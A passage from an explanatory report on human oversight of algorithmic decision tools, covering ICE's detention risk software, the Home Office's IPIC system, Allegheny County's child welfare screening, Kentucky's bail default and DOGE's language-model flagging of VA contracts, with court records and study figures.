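This works only if the reviewers have the information the original official could have obtained. In Poland, the file contained the clerk's choice from the list, not what the person had said, so reviewers would have needed to interview the person again or listen to a recording.

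An agency could also put test cases with known mistakes into the queue and count how many of the mistakes officials catch, as long as it removes the cases before they affect anyone. Computer logs would help too, by recording how long an official spent on a case, whether they opened the supporting documents, and whether they changed any answers before the final score. Time alone is a poor guide, since an experienced clerk may need only a minute for an easy case. But if a clerk spends ten seconds on every file and opens none of the documents, the agency can fairly conclude that the clerk isn't checking.

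An agency could test whether the paperwork deters officials from overriding by no longer requiring a written justification in half its offices, chosen at random. If overrides in those offices rose from 1% to 6%, officials in the other offices were probably accepting results they disagreed with. The agency would still need the blind review to learn whether the extra overrides were right.

Later outcomes can be a misleading test of a score's accuracy when the score changes what happens next. If VioGén rates a woman at extreme risk and police guard her day and night, the absence of another attack doesn't prove that the score was too high. A Polish man in profile III who was still unemployed a year later may have had poor prospects, or he may have been unemployed because the job centre had nothing to offer him.

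## Immigration tools in the United States and Britain

Polish clerks had to write a justification when they changed the computer's result, but could accept it without giving a reason. British immigration officials work under a similar rule. In the United States, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people, seems to have gone further and stopped its software from recommending release at all, though both governments can still say that a person decides every case.

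### What ICE's software could recommend

After an arrest, ICE has to decide whether someone waits for their deportation hearings in jail or at home. The law requires detention for some people, mostly because of criminal convictions. For the rest, an officer can detain them, set a bond of at least $1,500, which they lose if they don't turn up, or release them without payment (release on recognizance). Under the regulations, a person seeking release has to satisfy the officer that they aren't dangerous and will come to their hearings.

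In 2013 ICE began using the Risk Classification Assessment, a program that rates how dangerous a person is and how likely they are to abscond, then recommends what to do. An ICE supervisor makes the final decision. The list of possible recommendations later got shorter. In *Velesaca v. Decker*, the federal judge Hellerstein (2020) set out the plaintiffs' account of how this happened.

| Outcome | Could the tool recommend it in 2013? | After the 2015 change? | After the mid-2017 change? | Could an officer still choose it? |
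|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release on recognizance | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Release on bond | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Leave it to a supervisor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Detain without bond | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

David Hausman, then a doctoral student at Stanford, analysed ICE's records for the plaintiffs and concluded that the tool appeared to have lost the bond option around 2015 and the release option around 2017.

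After June 2017 the program still rated 322 people in New York as low risk on both counts, but it could no longer recommend releasing them. An officer had to override the tool to release one of them, unless it had left the case to a supervisor, but never had to override it to detain them.

### Release rates in New York

The New York Civil Liberties Union had to sue ICE to get the figures, according to its *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*. Hausman compared the decisions of ICE's New York office before and after 6 June 2017.

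| | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| **All cases** | 13,532 | 6,901 |
| Released | 2,227 (16%) | 109 (under 2%) |
| Bond set | 1,719 (13%) | 4 (under 0.1%) |
| **Rated low for both danger and flight** | 874 | 322 |
| Released | 348 (40%) | 9 (3%) |
| Bond set | 61 (7%) | 3 (1%) |
| Detained without bond | 465 (53%) | 310 (96%) |

The most useful figures in the table are for the low-risk group, whose rate of release or bond fell from 47% to 4%. A shift toward arresting more dangerous people wouldn't by itself explain that drop, because the office should still have released low-risk people at about the old rate. Someone rated low-risk in 2018 was much less likely to go home than a riskier person had been a few years before, when about 28% of people outside the low-risk group got release or bond. ICE may also have changed how it calculated the ratings,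 in which case the two low-risk groups wouldn't match exactly, but only an enormous mismatch could produce such a large drop.

Even before June 2017, the office detained more than half of the people its own software rated low risk. The release rate seems to have started falling earlier than the table suggests. Hellerstein put the overall rate at around 40% in 2013 and 2014, while the average for the whole period up to June 2017 was 29%, so it must have dropped before then. The loss of the bond recommendation in 2015 may have contributed, as may changes in whom ICE arrested or in what managers told officers to do. These totals don't show how much each contributed.

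### ICE's explanation

William Joyce, a deputy director of ICE's New York office, told the court that there was no policy of refusing release and that officers reviewed each person individually. He said that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year were of people with a conviction or pending criminal charges. He also said that more people nationwide were missing their hearings after ICE released them.

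This might explain why an office releases few people, but not why the number suddenly dropped so far. ICE never claimed that the share of people with criminal records had jumped around 2017, and the evidence before the judge showed that the agency was arresting more people without a criminal background.

To show that people were in charge, ICE's lawyers also said that the tool was leaving more cases to supervisors and that officers were departing from its recommendations more often. But the office released or set bond for only 113 people in the 27 months after the change, so few of the departures in that period can have helped the person under arrest.

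The same arguments do count against blaming the software for the fall in releases. When the tool referred a case to a supervisor without a recommendation, the supervisor could have released the person without overruling it, but supervisors almost never did. The plaintiffs themselves described the change to the tool and the New York office's refusal to release people as separate steps, made at around the same time. The most likely explanation is that managers wanted people detained, and that shortening the list of recommendations was one way to achieve that. The shorter list would have made detention look like the expert answer in every file, but the figures can't show how many officers it swayed.

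ICE's lawyers insisted that the decision was "squarely in the hands of ICE personnel" and did not argue that a blanket policy would have been legal. The case therefore depended on whether those personnel were deciding anything. Nobody had produced a memo or regulation containing the policy, so Hellerstein inferred it from the numbers. He had precedents for doing so. In 1994 a federal appeals court had treated a telecoms regulator's schedule of fines as binding because the regulator had applied it in over 300 cases and claimed to have departed from it in only eight.

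### Waiting for a judge

Anyone ICE detains this way can ask an immigration judge to reconsider. The plaintiffs said judges granted bond to about 40% of people who got a proper hearing. That is far above ICE's own rate, but a judge may see evidence the arresting officer never had, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to ask.

But the hearing comes late. Abraham Uzategui, one of the two men who brought the case, was living in New York with his wife and daughters when ICE arrested him on 18 February 2020. Police had charged him with petty theft two weeks earlier. He first appeared before an immigration judge on 3 March and got until 9 April, 51 days after his arrest, to prepare a bond application with a lawyer. Someone detained that long can lose a job or a home, even if the judge then releases them.

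Jose Velesaca, the other plaintiff, waited 34 days for a bond hearing, where the immigration judge denied him bond because of his two convictions for drunk driving. An ICE officer who had studied his file with an open mind might well have done the same. The lawsuit asked for someone to make that judgment at the start, rather than for release.

### The injunction and what followed

On 31 March 2020, with COVID-19 spreading through jails, Hellerstein ordered the New York office to stop applying any release practice stricter than the one it had used before 6 June 2017. He rejected a separate request about disabled detainees for lack of evidence. The order used the office's own past conduct as the standard, which included detaining 53% of low-risk people, although Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker* describes the order as a return to individual assessments of danger and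 flight risk. The order didn't mention the software. If the plaintiffs had the dates right, even a complete return to the practices of early June 2017 would have left the tool unable to recommend bond.

Within weeks the two sides were arguing over how ICE was carrying out the order. They settled in 2022, and ICE agreed to give everyone the settlement covered a fair chance at release or bond. In March 2025 the plaintiffs' lawyers returned to court and said that between January 2024 and February 2025 the New York office had released one person and offered bond to nobody, a detention rate of 99.8%, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported*. At that rate, one release implies a total of roughly 500 people. Most of those months fell under President Biden, so the practice can't be attributed to a single administration.

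A judge later ordered ICE to comply, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*. The public defender organisation, which brought the case with the NYCLU, says ICE's New York office had been either ignoring its own assessment tools or manipulating data to justify detention. The first fault calls for new instructions to officers, and the second for an outside check of the software. The 2025 dispute was about whom ICE released, and it is unclear whether officers still use the Risk Classification Assessment in 2026.

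### How IPIC picks the next case

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a system called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest what immigration enforcement staff should do next. Each of its *business rules* includes people who meet certain conditions, excludes people who meet others, and produces a recommendation about which action an official should consider. The Home Office gave this description to the data protection regulator, the ICO, which quoted it in a November 2024 notice on a freedom of information request. A rule starts with the widest possible pool of records, which the Home Office can then narrow.

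A hypothetical rule shows how this could go wrong. It might include everyone whose asylum claim has failed and whose time to appeal has run out, exclude anyone with another application pending, and recommend that an official consider removing the rest from the country. If a man sent in new evidence last week and nobody has logged it, the rule will still select him, because he meets the conditions for inclusion and nothing in the database excludes him. An official who reads the recommendation without opening his correspondence won't see the problem.

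IPIC also handles sensitive information. In its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, the campaign group Privacy International objects to the large-scale processing of migrants' personal data, including "special category data", which in British law covers things like health, ethnic origin and biometrics. Depending on how a rule used it, a record of someone's illness could exclude them from enforcement or make enforcement more likely.

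The Home Office told the regulator that the system saves staff from searching for the next record to work on, so they can spend the time on casework. That is a reasonable aim, since searching through spreadsheets doesn't protect anyone's rights. The system also recommends only that staff consider an action, so someone still has to decide whether to take it. Carelessly accepting a recommendation may do little harm if a second official studies the whole file before acting, but that acceptance becomes the decision if the second official assumes the first has already checked.

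### One button to agree

In November 2024, The Guardian reported on training manuals that the Home Office had released to campaigners. According to the manuals, an official who rejects a recommendation has to write an explanation and tick boxes giving the reasons. An official who accepts one presses a button and confirms that other Home Office systems are up to date, but doesn't have to explain anything. The government replied that a person remained responsible for each decision.

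Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* also reports that officials can change their decision for longer after rejecting a recommendation than after accepting one. The reason may be innocent, since accepting a recommendation could start other work that is awkward to reverse. But when the system recommends action against someone, officials have more time to reverse a decision to leave that person alone than a decision to pursue them.

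Privacy International asks what would stop officials with backlogs and "punishing targets" from approving whatever the tool recommends. Another example with invented numbers suggests that targets could lead even a conscientious official to do this. Suppose she has a seven-hour day and a target of 60 recommendations. Reading a file takes five minutes. Accepting the recommendation adds half a minute, and rejecting it adds ten because she has to explain why.

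- Reading all 60 files and accepting every recommendation: 60 × 5.5 = 330 minutes
- Time left in the day: 420 − 330 = 90 minutes
- Extra time for each rejection: 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 minutes
- Rejections she can fit in: 90 ÷ 9.5, or 9

If 12 of the 60 recommendations are wrong, she can't reject all 12 and meet her target in her normal hours. She has to work late, miss the target, or accept three recommendations she knows are wrong. She could also save time by reading less, but then she wouldn't know which recommendations were wrong. No manager has told her to approve bad recommendations, and the rules allow her to reject every one of them.

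This criticism is of the design and doesn't establish how British officials behave. They may have generous targets, or they may routinely reject recommendations despite the typing this requires. The share of recommendations they reject would be some evidence, but on its own it would be no more conclusive than it was in Poland.

Privacy International filed its complaint with the ICO on 18 August 2025. It covers IPIC and a second program, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool. The regulator could ban the Home Office from using the algorithms unlawfully, according to Computer Weekly, but no outcome is known. Privacy International had already won a complaint about GPS tagging of asylum seekers.

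### Reasons for agreeing

There is a good case for making officials explain why they depart from a recommendation. An official who rejects one because she likes a man's accent, or because he comes from her home town, should have to give a written reason. Supervisors can use these reasons to spot favouritism, and the people who maintain the rules can use them to see where the rules are failing. Australia's health department would have learned more about its home care algorithm from assessors' written objections than from monitoring the assessors through their employers' contracts.

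All of this also applies when an official accepts a recommendation. She can do so out of prejudice or because she wants to finish work on time. The file will show only a click, so neither her supervisor nor the lawyer for the person affected can tell whether she read anything. Requiring reasons only when officials reject a recommendation makes them accountable to the software's designers but not to the people whose cases they handle.

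A symmetrical rule would require the same of an official whether she accepted or rejected the tool's recommendation. She would name the fact in the file that persuaded her, and would have the same amount of time to change either decision. Her target would have to allow time for writing these explanations, and supervisors would check samples of both acceptances and rejections. If rejections needed a second signature, acceptances would too. For ICE, symmetry would begin with what the tool can recommend. If it can recommend detention, it should also be able to recommend bond and release, or else it should only show the officer its risk ratings.

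The obvious objection is that writing reasons for every acceptance would use up much of the time that IPIC is meant to save. Officials would also soon be pasting in a stock sentence, much as Bainbridge's plant operators filled in their logs without noticing the numbers. Asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, and only after the official has chosen, would take less time. Officials couldn't avoid giving reasons by agreeing with the tool, and in most cases they wouldn't have to give any.

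An agency could also require written reasons based on the outcome, whatever the software recommended. An ICE officer would then write a reason for every detention, and a Home Office official for every step towards removing someone. This rule is biased against the harsher choice, because it makes that choice more work. But most of the harm from a wrong detention falls on the detained person, and an official with a queue to clear has little reason to think about that harm unless the procedure requires it.

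A government could defend making a tool's recommendations easier to accept than to reject if it had tested the tool and found it right much more often than the officials who overrule it. The extra work required for rejections would then prevent more mistakes than it caused. To make this case, the government would need to measure the error rates of both the recommendations and the rejections. This defence wouldn't apply to ICE's tool after 2017, because a program that can't recommend release will be wrong about everyone who should be released, except those whose cases it refers to a supervisor.

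## Tools that officials kept overruling: Allegheny County and Kentucky

Polish job centre clerks changed fewer than 4% of their computer's results, but child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, closed between a fifth and a third of the reports that their software had marked for mandatory investigation. Bail judges in Kentucky overruled a recommendation of release so often that more than half of its initial effect had disappeared within five years. Officials in Allegheny County and Kentucky kept control of the decision, though this didn't always help the families and defendants.

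### How the county scores a call

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has 1.2 million residents. Teachers, doctors, police officers, relatives and anonymous callers report concerns about children to its child welfare office. State law requires an investigation of any allegation that meets the legal definition of abuse. Most reports are of neglect instead, and staff decide whether to investigate those.

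Child welfare staff in Allegheny County have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model built from county records, since August 2016. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes how they used the first version.

1. A call screener takes the report, looks up the family in the county's records and recommends whether to investigate.
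2. The screener runs the tool, which makes two predictions for each child. One is the chance that somebody will report the child again within two years if the county doesn't investigate. The other is the chance that the child will enter foster care within two years if it does.
3. The tool turns each prediction into a score from 1 to 20 and shows only the highest. If one child scores 1 and 15 and a sibling scores 10 and 3, the screen shows 15.
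4. A supervisor reads the report and the score, and decides.

A foster care score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory screen-in", meaning an investigation by default, but a supervisor could still close the report after documenting the reasons. Cheng and colleagues found that supervisors did so for 21% of the children with this flag. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff closed 34% of flagged cases. The two papers cover different periods and count cases differently.

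The county has since changed the rules. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) explains that the screen now shows a "High Risk Protocol" notice, without a number, if the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger. A low-risk notice recommends closing reports with low scores and no young children. A screener needs a supervisor's approval to close a high-risk report, but not to investigate a low-risk one.

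The tool uses nothing from the call itself. One caseworker told Cheng and colleagues that the score would not reflect a report that "Dad killed Mom in front of the kids".

### When the screen showed the wrong score

For more than a year after the launch, a fault made some database queries return zero, so the tool could score a parent with a long record as if they had none. The county disclosed the problem, and De-Arteaga and colleagues used it as a natural experiment, one that would have been unethical to run deliberately. They recalculated the score each family should have had and compared it with the score the tool had shown.

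Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017. They left out families already under investigation, reports that the law required the county to investigate, and reports without a score.

Staff did pay some attention to the tool. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the launch, probably because it investigates as many as it has staff for, but it chose different families. Among reports with a correct foster care score of 18 or more, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

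| Score on the screen | Correct score | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 15 | Higher than shown | Almost 60% |
| 11 to 15 | The same or lower | About 30% |
| Mandatory investigation | All cases with this flag | 66% |
| Mandatory investigation | Below the mandatory level | 57% |

Staff investigated the families who should have had a mandatory flag about equally often whatever score the screen showed, even when the displayed foster care score was more than 12 points too low. If they had simply followed the screen, they would have investigated families with similar displayed scores at similar rates, regardless of the correct scores.

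A "correct" score is only what the model would have produced from the right records, so matching it doesn't prove that staff made the right decision. The results of investigations offer some better evidence, because the investigators who visit families don't see the score. In the 11 to 15 band, the county opened a case for services for more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

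Staff did less well with scores that were too high. Outside the top band, De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no comparable correction for families whose scores were too high, and staff still investigated 57% of those with a false mandatory flag. Staff also had an unusual advantage, because their records system still held the information the tool had lost. The study is therefore good evidence that people can catch a tool working from false data, but weaker evidence that they can improve on one that is working properly.

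### Racial gaps with and without the staff

Over half of the county's reports involve a Black child, although 13.5% of its residents are Black. Cheng and colleagues asked what would happen if the county stopped using its staff's judgment and investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. The county later sent them a corrected dataset, and *Extended Analysis* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the work with it.

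| Black and white children investigated | First analysis | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% and 41.2%, a gap of 11.3 points | 50.5% and 42.7%, a gap of 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 71.0% and 51.0%, a gap of 20 points | 67.9% and 50.0%, a gap of 17.9 points |
| Staff using the tool | 61.8% and 52.8%, a gap of 9 points | 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points |

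In both datasets, the racial gap in the staff's decisions was less than half that of the tool alone. But the corrected gap was almost the same as it had been before the staff used the tool.

The comparison also depends on the cut-off of 15. Cheng and colleagues chose it partly because it would lead to about as many investigations as staff had ordered. In the corrected data it leads to many more, covering about 59% of Black and white children combined, compared with 47% under the staff's decisions. A higher overall rate allows a larger gap between the two groups, but it can't explain the whole difference, because the tool alone would have made a Black child 36% more likely than a white child to be investigated, compared with 16% under the staff's decisions.

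The correction also reversed the comparison between the tool and staff. In the first analysis, the tool alone was correct for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%. In the corrected analysis, the tool was correct for 48.4% and staff for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data can show which is more accurate. As with VioGén's scores, later outcomes are a poor test of accuracy, because an investigation changes what happens to the child.

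Cheng and colleagues also observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in 2021. They thought the tool scored families too high if they had long public records, and too low if they could afford private therapists, whose services don't appear in county data. Most were not trying to reduce the racial gap, but correcting for this narrowed it because Black families in the county have more contact with public agencies.

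In one case, a judge had told the county to look into a family whose child was already locked up. The score was 20, but the caseworker wanted to close the report because an investigation could not help a child in custody. In another, a friend had reported a mother of four for drug use and neglect. The score was only 11, but the caseworker recommended investigating because the family also had young children, a past truancy report and serious dental problems.

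Rittenhouse and colleagues, who studied 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019, give the tool more credit. They found that the racial gap in investigations was 10.9 points before the tool was introduced and shrank by 3.3 points afterward. The gap shrank most, by 6 points, among families with scores of 18 to 20. Most of these families faced investigation by default, and the results suggest that the default led staff to investigate high-risk white families they had been passing over.

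Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they helped build the tool under contract to the county. Their paper reports some results that are unfavorable to the tool. Across all reports, the racial gap dropped sharply in the tool's first year and then widened again. Among families with the highest scores, a larger share of all reports than before led to an investigation but not to a foster care placement within six months. This is consistent with a default that sends more of these families to investigation.

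Both papers could be right. Staff using the tool produced a smaller racial gap than the tool would have produced alone, and perhaps a smaller one than before they had it. A default may not be necessary to narrow the gap. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in another child protection agency, access to a risk score reduced racial gaps among low-risk children.

Some apparent overrides may involve little thought about the score. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers ignored mid-range scores. When a very high or low score conflicted with their own view, they usually explained it away, for example by pointing out that it relied too much on old data.

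### The county's defence and its critics

On its page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county says the software is meant "to support, not replace, professional judgment". It cites an outside evaluation and an ethics review that approved the tool, mainly because it was more accurate than the earlier approach. But the evaluation, as Cheng and colleagues summarise it, found that decisions to investigate became more accurate while decisions to close a report may have become slightly less accurate. The county's claim about professional judgment is easier to accept, because the county let outsiders count how often staff disagreed with the tool.

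Critics object that the model predicts whether a child will be reported again or placed in foster care, which is not the same as whether the child will be harmed. Both outcomes depend on what neighbours, officials and courts decide to do. If people report Black families too readily, the model will predict more reports about them. Staff can correct for this in a particular case, as some told Cheng and colleagues they did, but the scores will still reflect the excess reports.

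The writer Virginia Eubanks and the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform have also worried that the county might someday try to save money by automating the decision. Michigan's unemployment agency did something similar when it rejected a design that kept an examiner in charge. Oregon stopped using a child welfare algorithm and California abandoned plans for one, in both cases partly over racial equity. In October 2026, Allegheny County still described its tool as in use.

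### Kentucky's default of release

Kentucky has scored defendants' risk before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. By 2011 its tool was a checklist, mostly about criminal history, used to predict whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. A score of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. A court employee phoned a judge within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival in jail and described the case. The judge then set bail, usually in a few minutes, and could ask for the risk level or ignore it.

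Kentucky's House Bill 463, which took effect on 8 June 2011, required judges to consider a defendant's risk level. It also recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports these details.

Following the default would have required judges to change their habits substantially. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing people without money bail in only 32%. To match judges' existing practice, the legislature would have had to draw the line below 4 points instead of below 14. A judge could therefore fully accept the score and still overrule the default because she wanted to take less risk than the legislature did.

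### The first effect and how it faded

Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, compared bail decisions in more than a million Kentucky criminal cases before and after the law. In the first months, release without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, The Intercept (2020) reported. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the median judge overruled the default about two thirds of the time.

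The number of people who left jail rose only a little, presumably because some of the people judges now released without money bail would otherwise have paid it. Stevenson also found that missed hearings and pretrial crime increased, so the judges' caution had some basis. Still, a legislature may reasonably accept some extra risk to keep people out of jail before trial.

In a comparison over time, the effects of other changes can look like the effect of the default. House Bill 463 was about 150 pages long, and one part required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Albright therefore excluded those offences and analysed about 131,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, a period in which the scoring formula did not change.

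Albright's first method compares the change for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. The second uses only defendants near the cutoff between moderate and high risk. Someone with 13 points got the recommendation and someone with 14 didn't, although they were almost equally risky. Judges might have treated them differently even without the recommendation, because they heard "moderate" for one and "high" for the other. So Albright measured the difference at the cutoff before and after the law, and attributed the increase to the law.

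Release without money bail rose, in relative terms, by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants and by about 40% for those near the cutoff. From a starting rate of about a third, a 50% increase is roughly 16 percentage points, close to Stevenson's figure of 13.

Some of that increase came from judges who had previously ignored the risk level and now had to hear it. Albright estimated that judges were already using it in about 80% of cases. By that estimate, the recommendation alone accounts for an increase of 30% to 40% near the cutoff. Release also rose by about 15 percentage points for people accused of misdemeanours who had no risk factors, though judges could easily have seen that they were low risk without the software.

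Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because if a released person committed a crime, the judge could say that she had followed the law's advice. The results show that judges responded to more than new information, but that could also be because they wanted to respect the legislature or preferred the option that didn't require a reason.

ICE's detention software is a partial parallel. Albright cites later work by Hausman, who found that ICE's release rate halved after the software stopped recommending release, though the risk ratings changed at the same time.

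### Whose default the judges overruled

In a 2019 paper, Albright found that the racial gap in Kentucky bail decisions grew after the law. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe two causes. Judges in whiter counties followed the default more often, and among defendants at low or moderate risk, judges overruled it more often for Black defendants than for white defendants.

The first cause can produce a gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose one county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and its judges follow the default 70% of the time. Another has 500 of each, and its judges follow it 40% of the time.

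- White defendants released: (900 × 0.7 + 500 × 0.4) ÷ 1,400 = 59%
- Black defendants released: (100 × 0.7 + 500 × 0.4) ÷ 600 = 45%

The statewide gap is 14 points, and all of it comes from where people live, so replacing a few prejudiced judges wouldn't close it. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she accounted for different regional trends. That is compatible with Albright's finding about counties, but it makes the law's overall racial effect less certain.

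Another comparison suggests that overruling a tool can do harm. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, RAND reports that judges who often followed the recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as judges who seldom did. Both groups' defendants reoffended at the same rate, and racial gaps in detention were smaller where judges followed the tool more. If the two groups handled similar defendants, the judges who overruled the tool jailed many more people with no visible gain in safety.

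### Why overruling worked better in Allegheny

The clearest difference is what the officials knew. Allegheny's screeners had the caller's account, which the tool didn't use, and could open the family's records themselves. A Kentucky judge had a short phone call. It gave her details of the alleged offence, but much of what she heard about the defendant's record was already in the score. She had less information to correct the score with, so her own habits probably affected her decisions more.

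Allegheny's staff had also learned to read the records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. Bainbridge saw the same problem in automated plants whose operators had never run them by hand.

Professional standing helps explain why officials were willing to disagree with the tools, but it doesn't show whether they were right. Kentucky's judges had high standing. Polish clerks feared their supervisors, whereas in Allegheny the supervisors made the final decision. Those supervisors already reviewed every report, so closing a flagged one mainly added the work of documenting their reasons.

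A heavy caseload can lead officials either to accept a tool's recommendation or to reject it. Polish clerks had little time and accepted the computer's answer, but Kentucky judges had only minutes and often rejected it. The judges could do so in a few words, while the clerks had to write a detailed justification. Allegheny County was short of investigators. About 26% of children in the corrected data had a mandatory flag, and obeying every flag would have left less capacity to investigate other families whose calls worried the staff more. Staff may have overridden some flags to save investigators for those families.

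Judges are also blamed more for releasing defendants than for jailing them, because the public can see when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody can find out whether a jailed defendant would have. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* points to the political pressure on judges who must win and keep their posts. Albright cites a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. The default could protect a judge from some of this pressure, but perhaps not for long if voters blamed her anyway.

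Allegheny's staff might have feared blame too, since a child could die after they closed a report. They corrected scores that were too low more reliably than scores that were too high, which would fit that fear. But staff who cared only about blame would not have closed so many reports that carried a mandatory flag.

How long a default keeps affecting decisions may depend mostly on monitoring. Allegheny's supervisors had to document and review their reasons for closing a flagged report, and Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the racial gap stayed smaller among the highest-scoring reports but widened again across all reports. In Kentucky, where judges could override the default with a spoken phrase, its effect faded. This evidence is suggestive at best, because high-scoring families differ from others in many ways and none of these studies compared monitored judges with unmonitored ones.

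Closer monitoring could also discourage good overrides, as fear of supervisors may have done in Poland. Kentucky could reduce that risk by asking judges who override the score for one fact that it leaves out, and checking a sample of their answers. A judge who knew something new about the defendant could state it in a sentence, but "flight risk" would no longer be enough as a reason, because the score already includes a prediction of whether the defendant will miss court.

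## Language models and cancelled contracts and grants in US agencies

In 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) used a *language model* to write reasons, each about a sentence long, for cancelling federal grants and contracts. A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text that writes replies to a person's instructions, called a *prompt*. ChatGPT is the best-known example.

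President Trump created DOGE by executive order in January 2025. Its teams were supposed to advise the heads of agencies, who kept the power to decide, and the government's lawyers told the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory". So in both cases below, an advisory body was using an advisory tool. Another order, in February, gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants.

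### How a contract became "munchable"

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, and had about 76,000 contracts to review. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, started work there for DOGE on 17 March 2025. The next day he finished the first version of a tool to flag contracts, using AI to help write the code. ProPublica (2025), an American investigative newsroom, obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts, interviewed Lavingia and showed the material to half a dozen experts.

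The tool ran each contract through a language model twice, first to extract details such as the contract number and total value, and then to decide whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the VA could cancel. Both times, the model received only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words, which usually contain little more than summary information.

The prompt instructed the model to spare "direct patient care" and to flag work that VA staff could easily do themselves, as well as anything related to diversity, equity and inclusion, which the prompt didn't define. The model also had to assess whether prices were reasonable, with nothing to compare them to. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract. ProPublica noted that OpenAI's models could by then take in more than 50 times as much text. A better model would have processed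 the whole contract, but it would still have lacked a sound basis for judging what the VA could do without.

The model valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. It had sometimes copied an irrelevant number from the page, although a public database held the right figures. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected these errors.

Wrong labels were harder to correct because each came with a plausible explanation. The prompt began with an instruction to spare healthcare IT that directly supports patient care, according to the text reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*. The model still flagged internet service for VA offices because it was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". For a contract to maintain the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, the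 model filled in every field as "not found", then labelled the contract munchable because it had no evidence of essential medical work. Michigan's unemployment agency had made a similar mistake when it treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud.

Lavingia revised the prompt as he went along. ProPublica found that the only clarifications made in response to past errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, not contracts it had wrongly flagged. Lavingia thought a DOGE colleague had probably complained that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough.

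### What the VA did with the list

Lavingia gave VA employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top. He said that nobody cancelled a contract "without human review", and that he would never recommend simply following his code's output. The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the exercise a "commonsense precedent" and said that contracting experts and senior staff were among those who reviewed each decision. He also said the VA wouldn't cancel services to veterans, or work it couldn't do itself, without a contingency plan.

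VA staff told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. It isn't known how long anyone had to check Lavingia's list. Earlier in the year, before he arrived, DOGE sometimes gave staff little time to defend a contract, and one employee recalled having only a few hours. An internal email limited the defence to 255 characters, about 40 words. The AI tool didn't cause those limits, but they suggest that DOGE wanted to hear little argument.

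The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts overall, and ProPublica confirmed that at least two dozen of those had been flagged. One paid for maintaining a gene sequencing device used in cancer research, and another for tools to measure and improve nursing care. Even if all 600 had been flagged, more than 70% of the flagged contracts were still in place when ProPublica published its report in June 2025. Reviewers may have rejected those flags or may not have reached them yet. A contract could also have been flagged but cancelled for other reasons, so the public evidence shows only that a badly flawed tool influenced which contracts officials looked at, not that its output decided whether any were cancelled.

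The VA's staffing plans made one of the criteria especially doubtful. The model flagged more than 500 contracts as work that VA staff could easily take over. Trump officials said at the time that they aimed to cut around 80,000 of the VA's nearly 500,000 employees, and Lavingia acknowledged that the VA was under a hiring freeze. A reviewer who knew about the freeze had good reason to question all of these flags. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations, and ProPublica reported that they also raised concerns about the use of AI.

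### From grant description to termination notice

More is known about the second case because a court forced the government to hand over its files. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) funds research, archives, museums and public education. Outside experts, agency staff and a council of private citizens normally consider an application before the chairperson decides. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there for about two decades, could remember the agency ending only a couple of grants early, after the recipients broke the terms.

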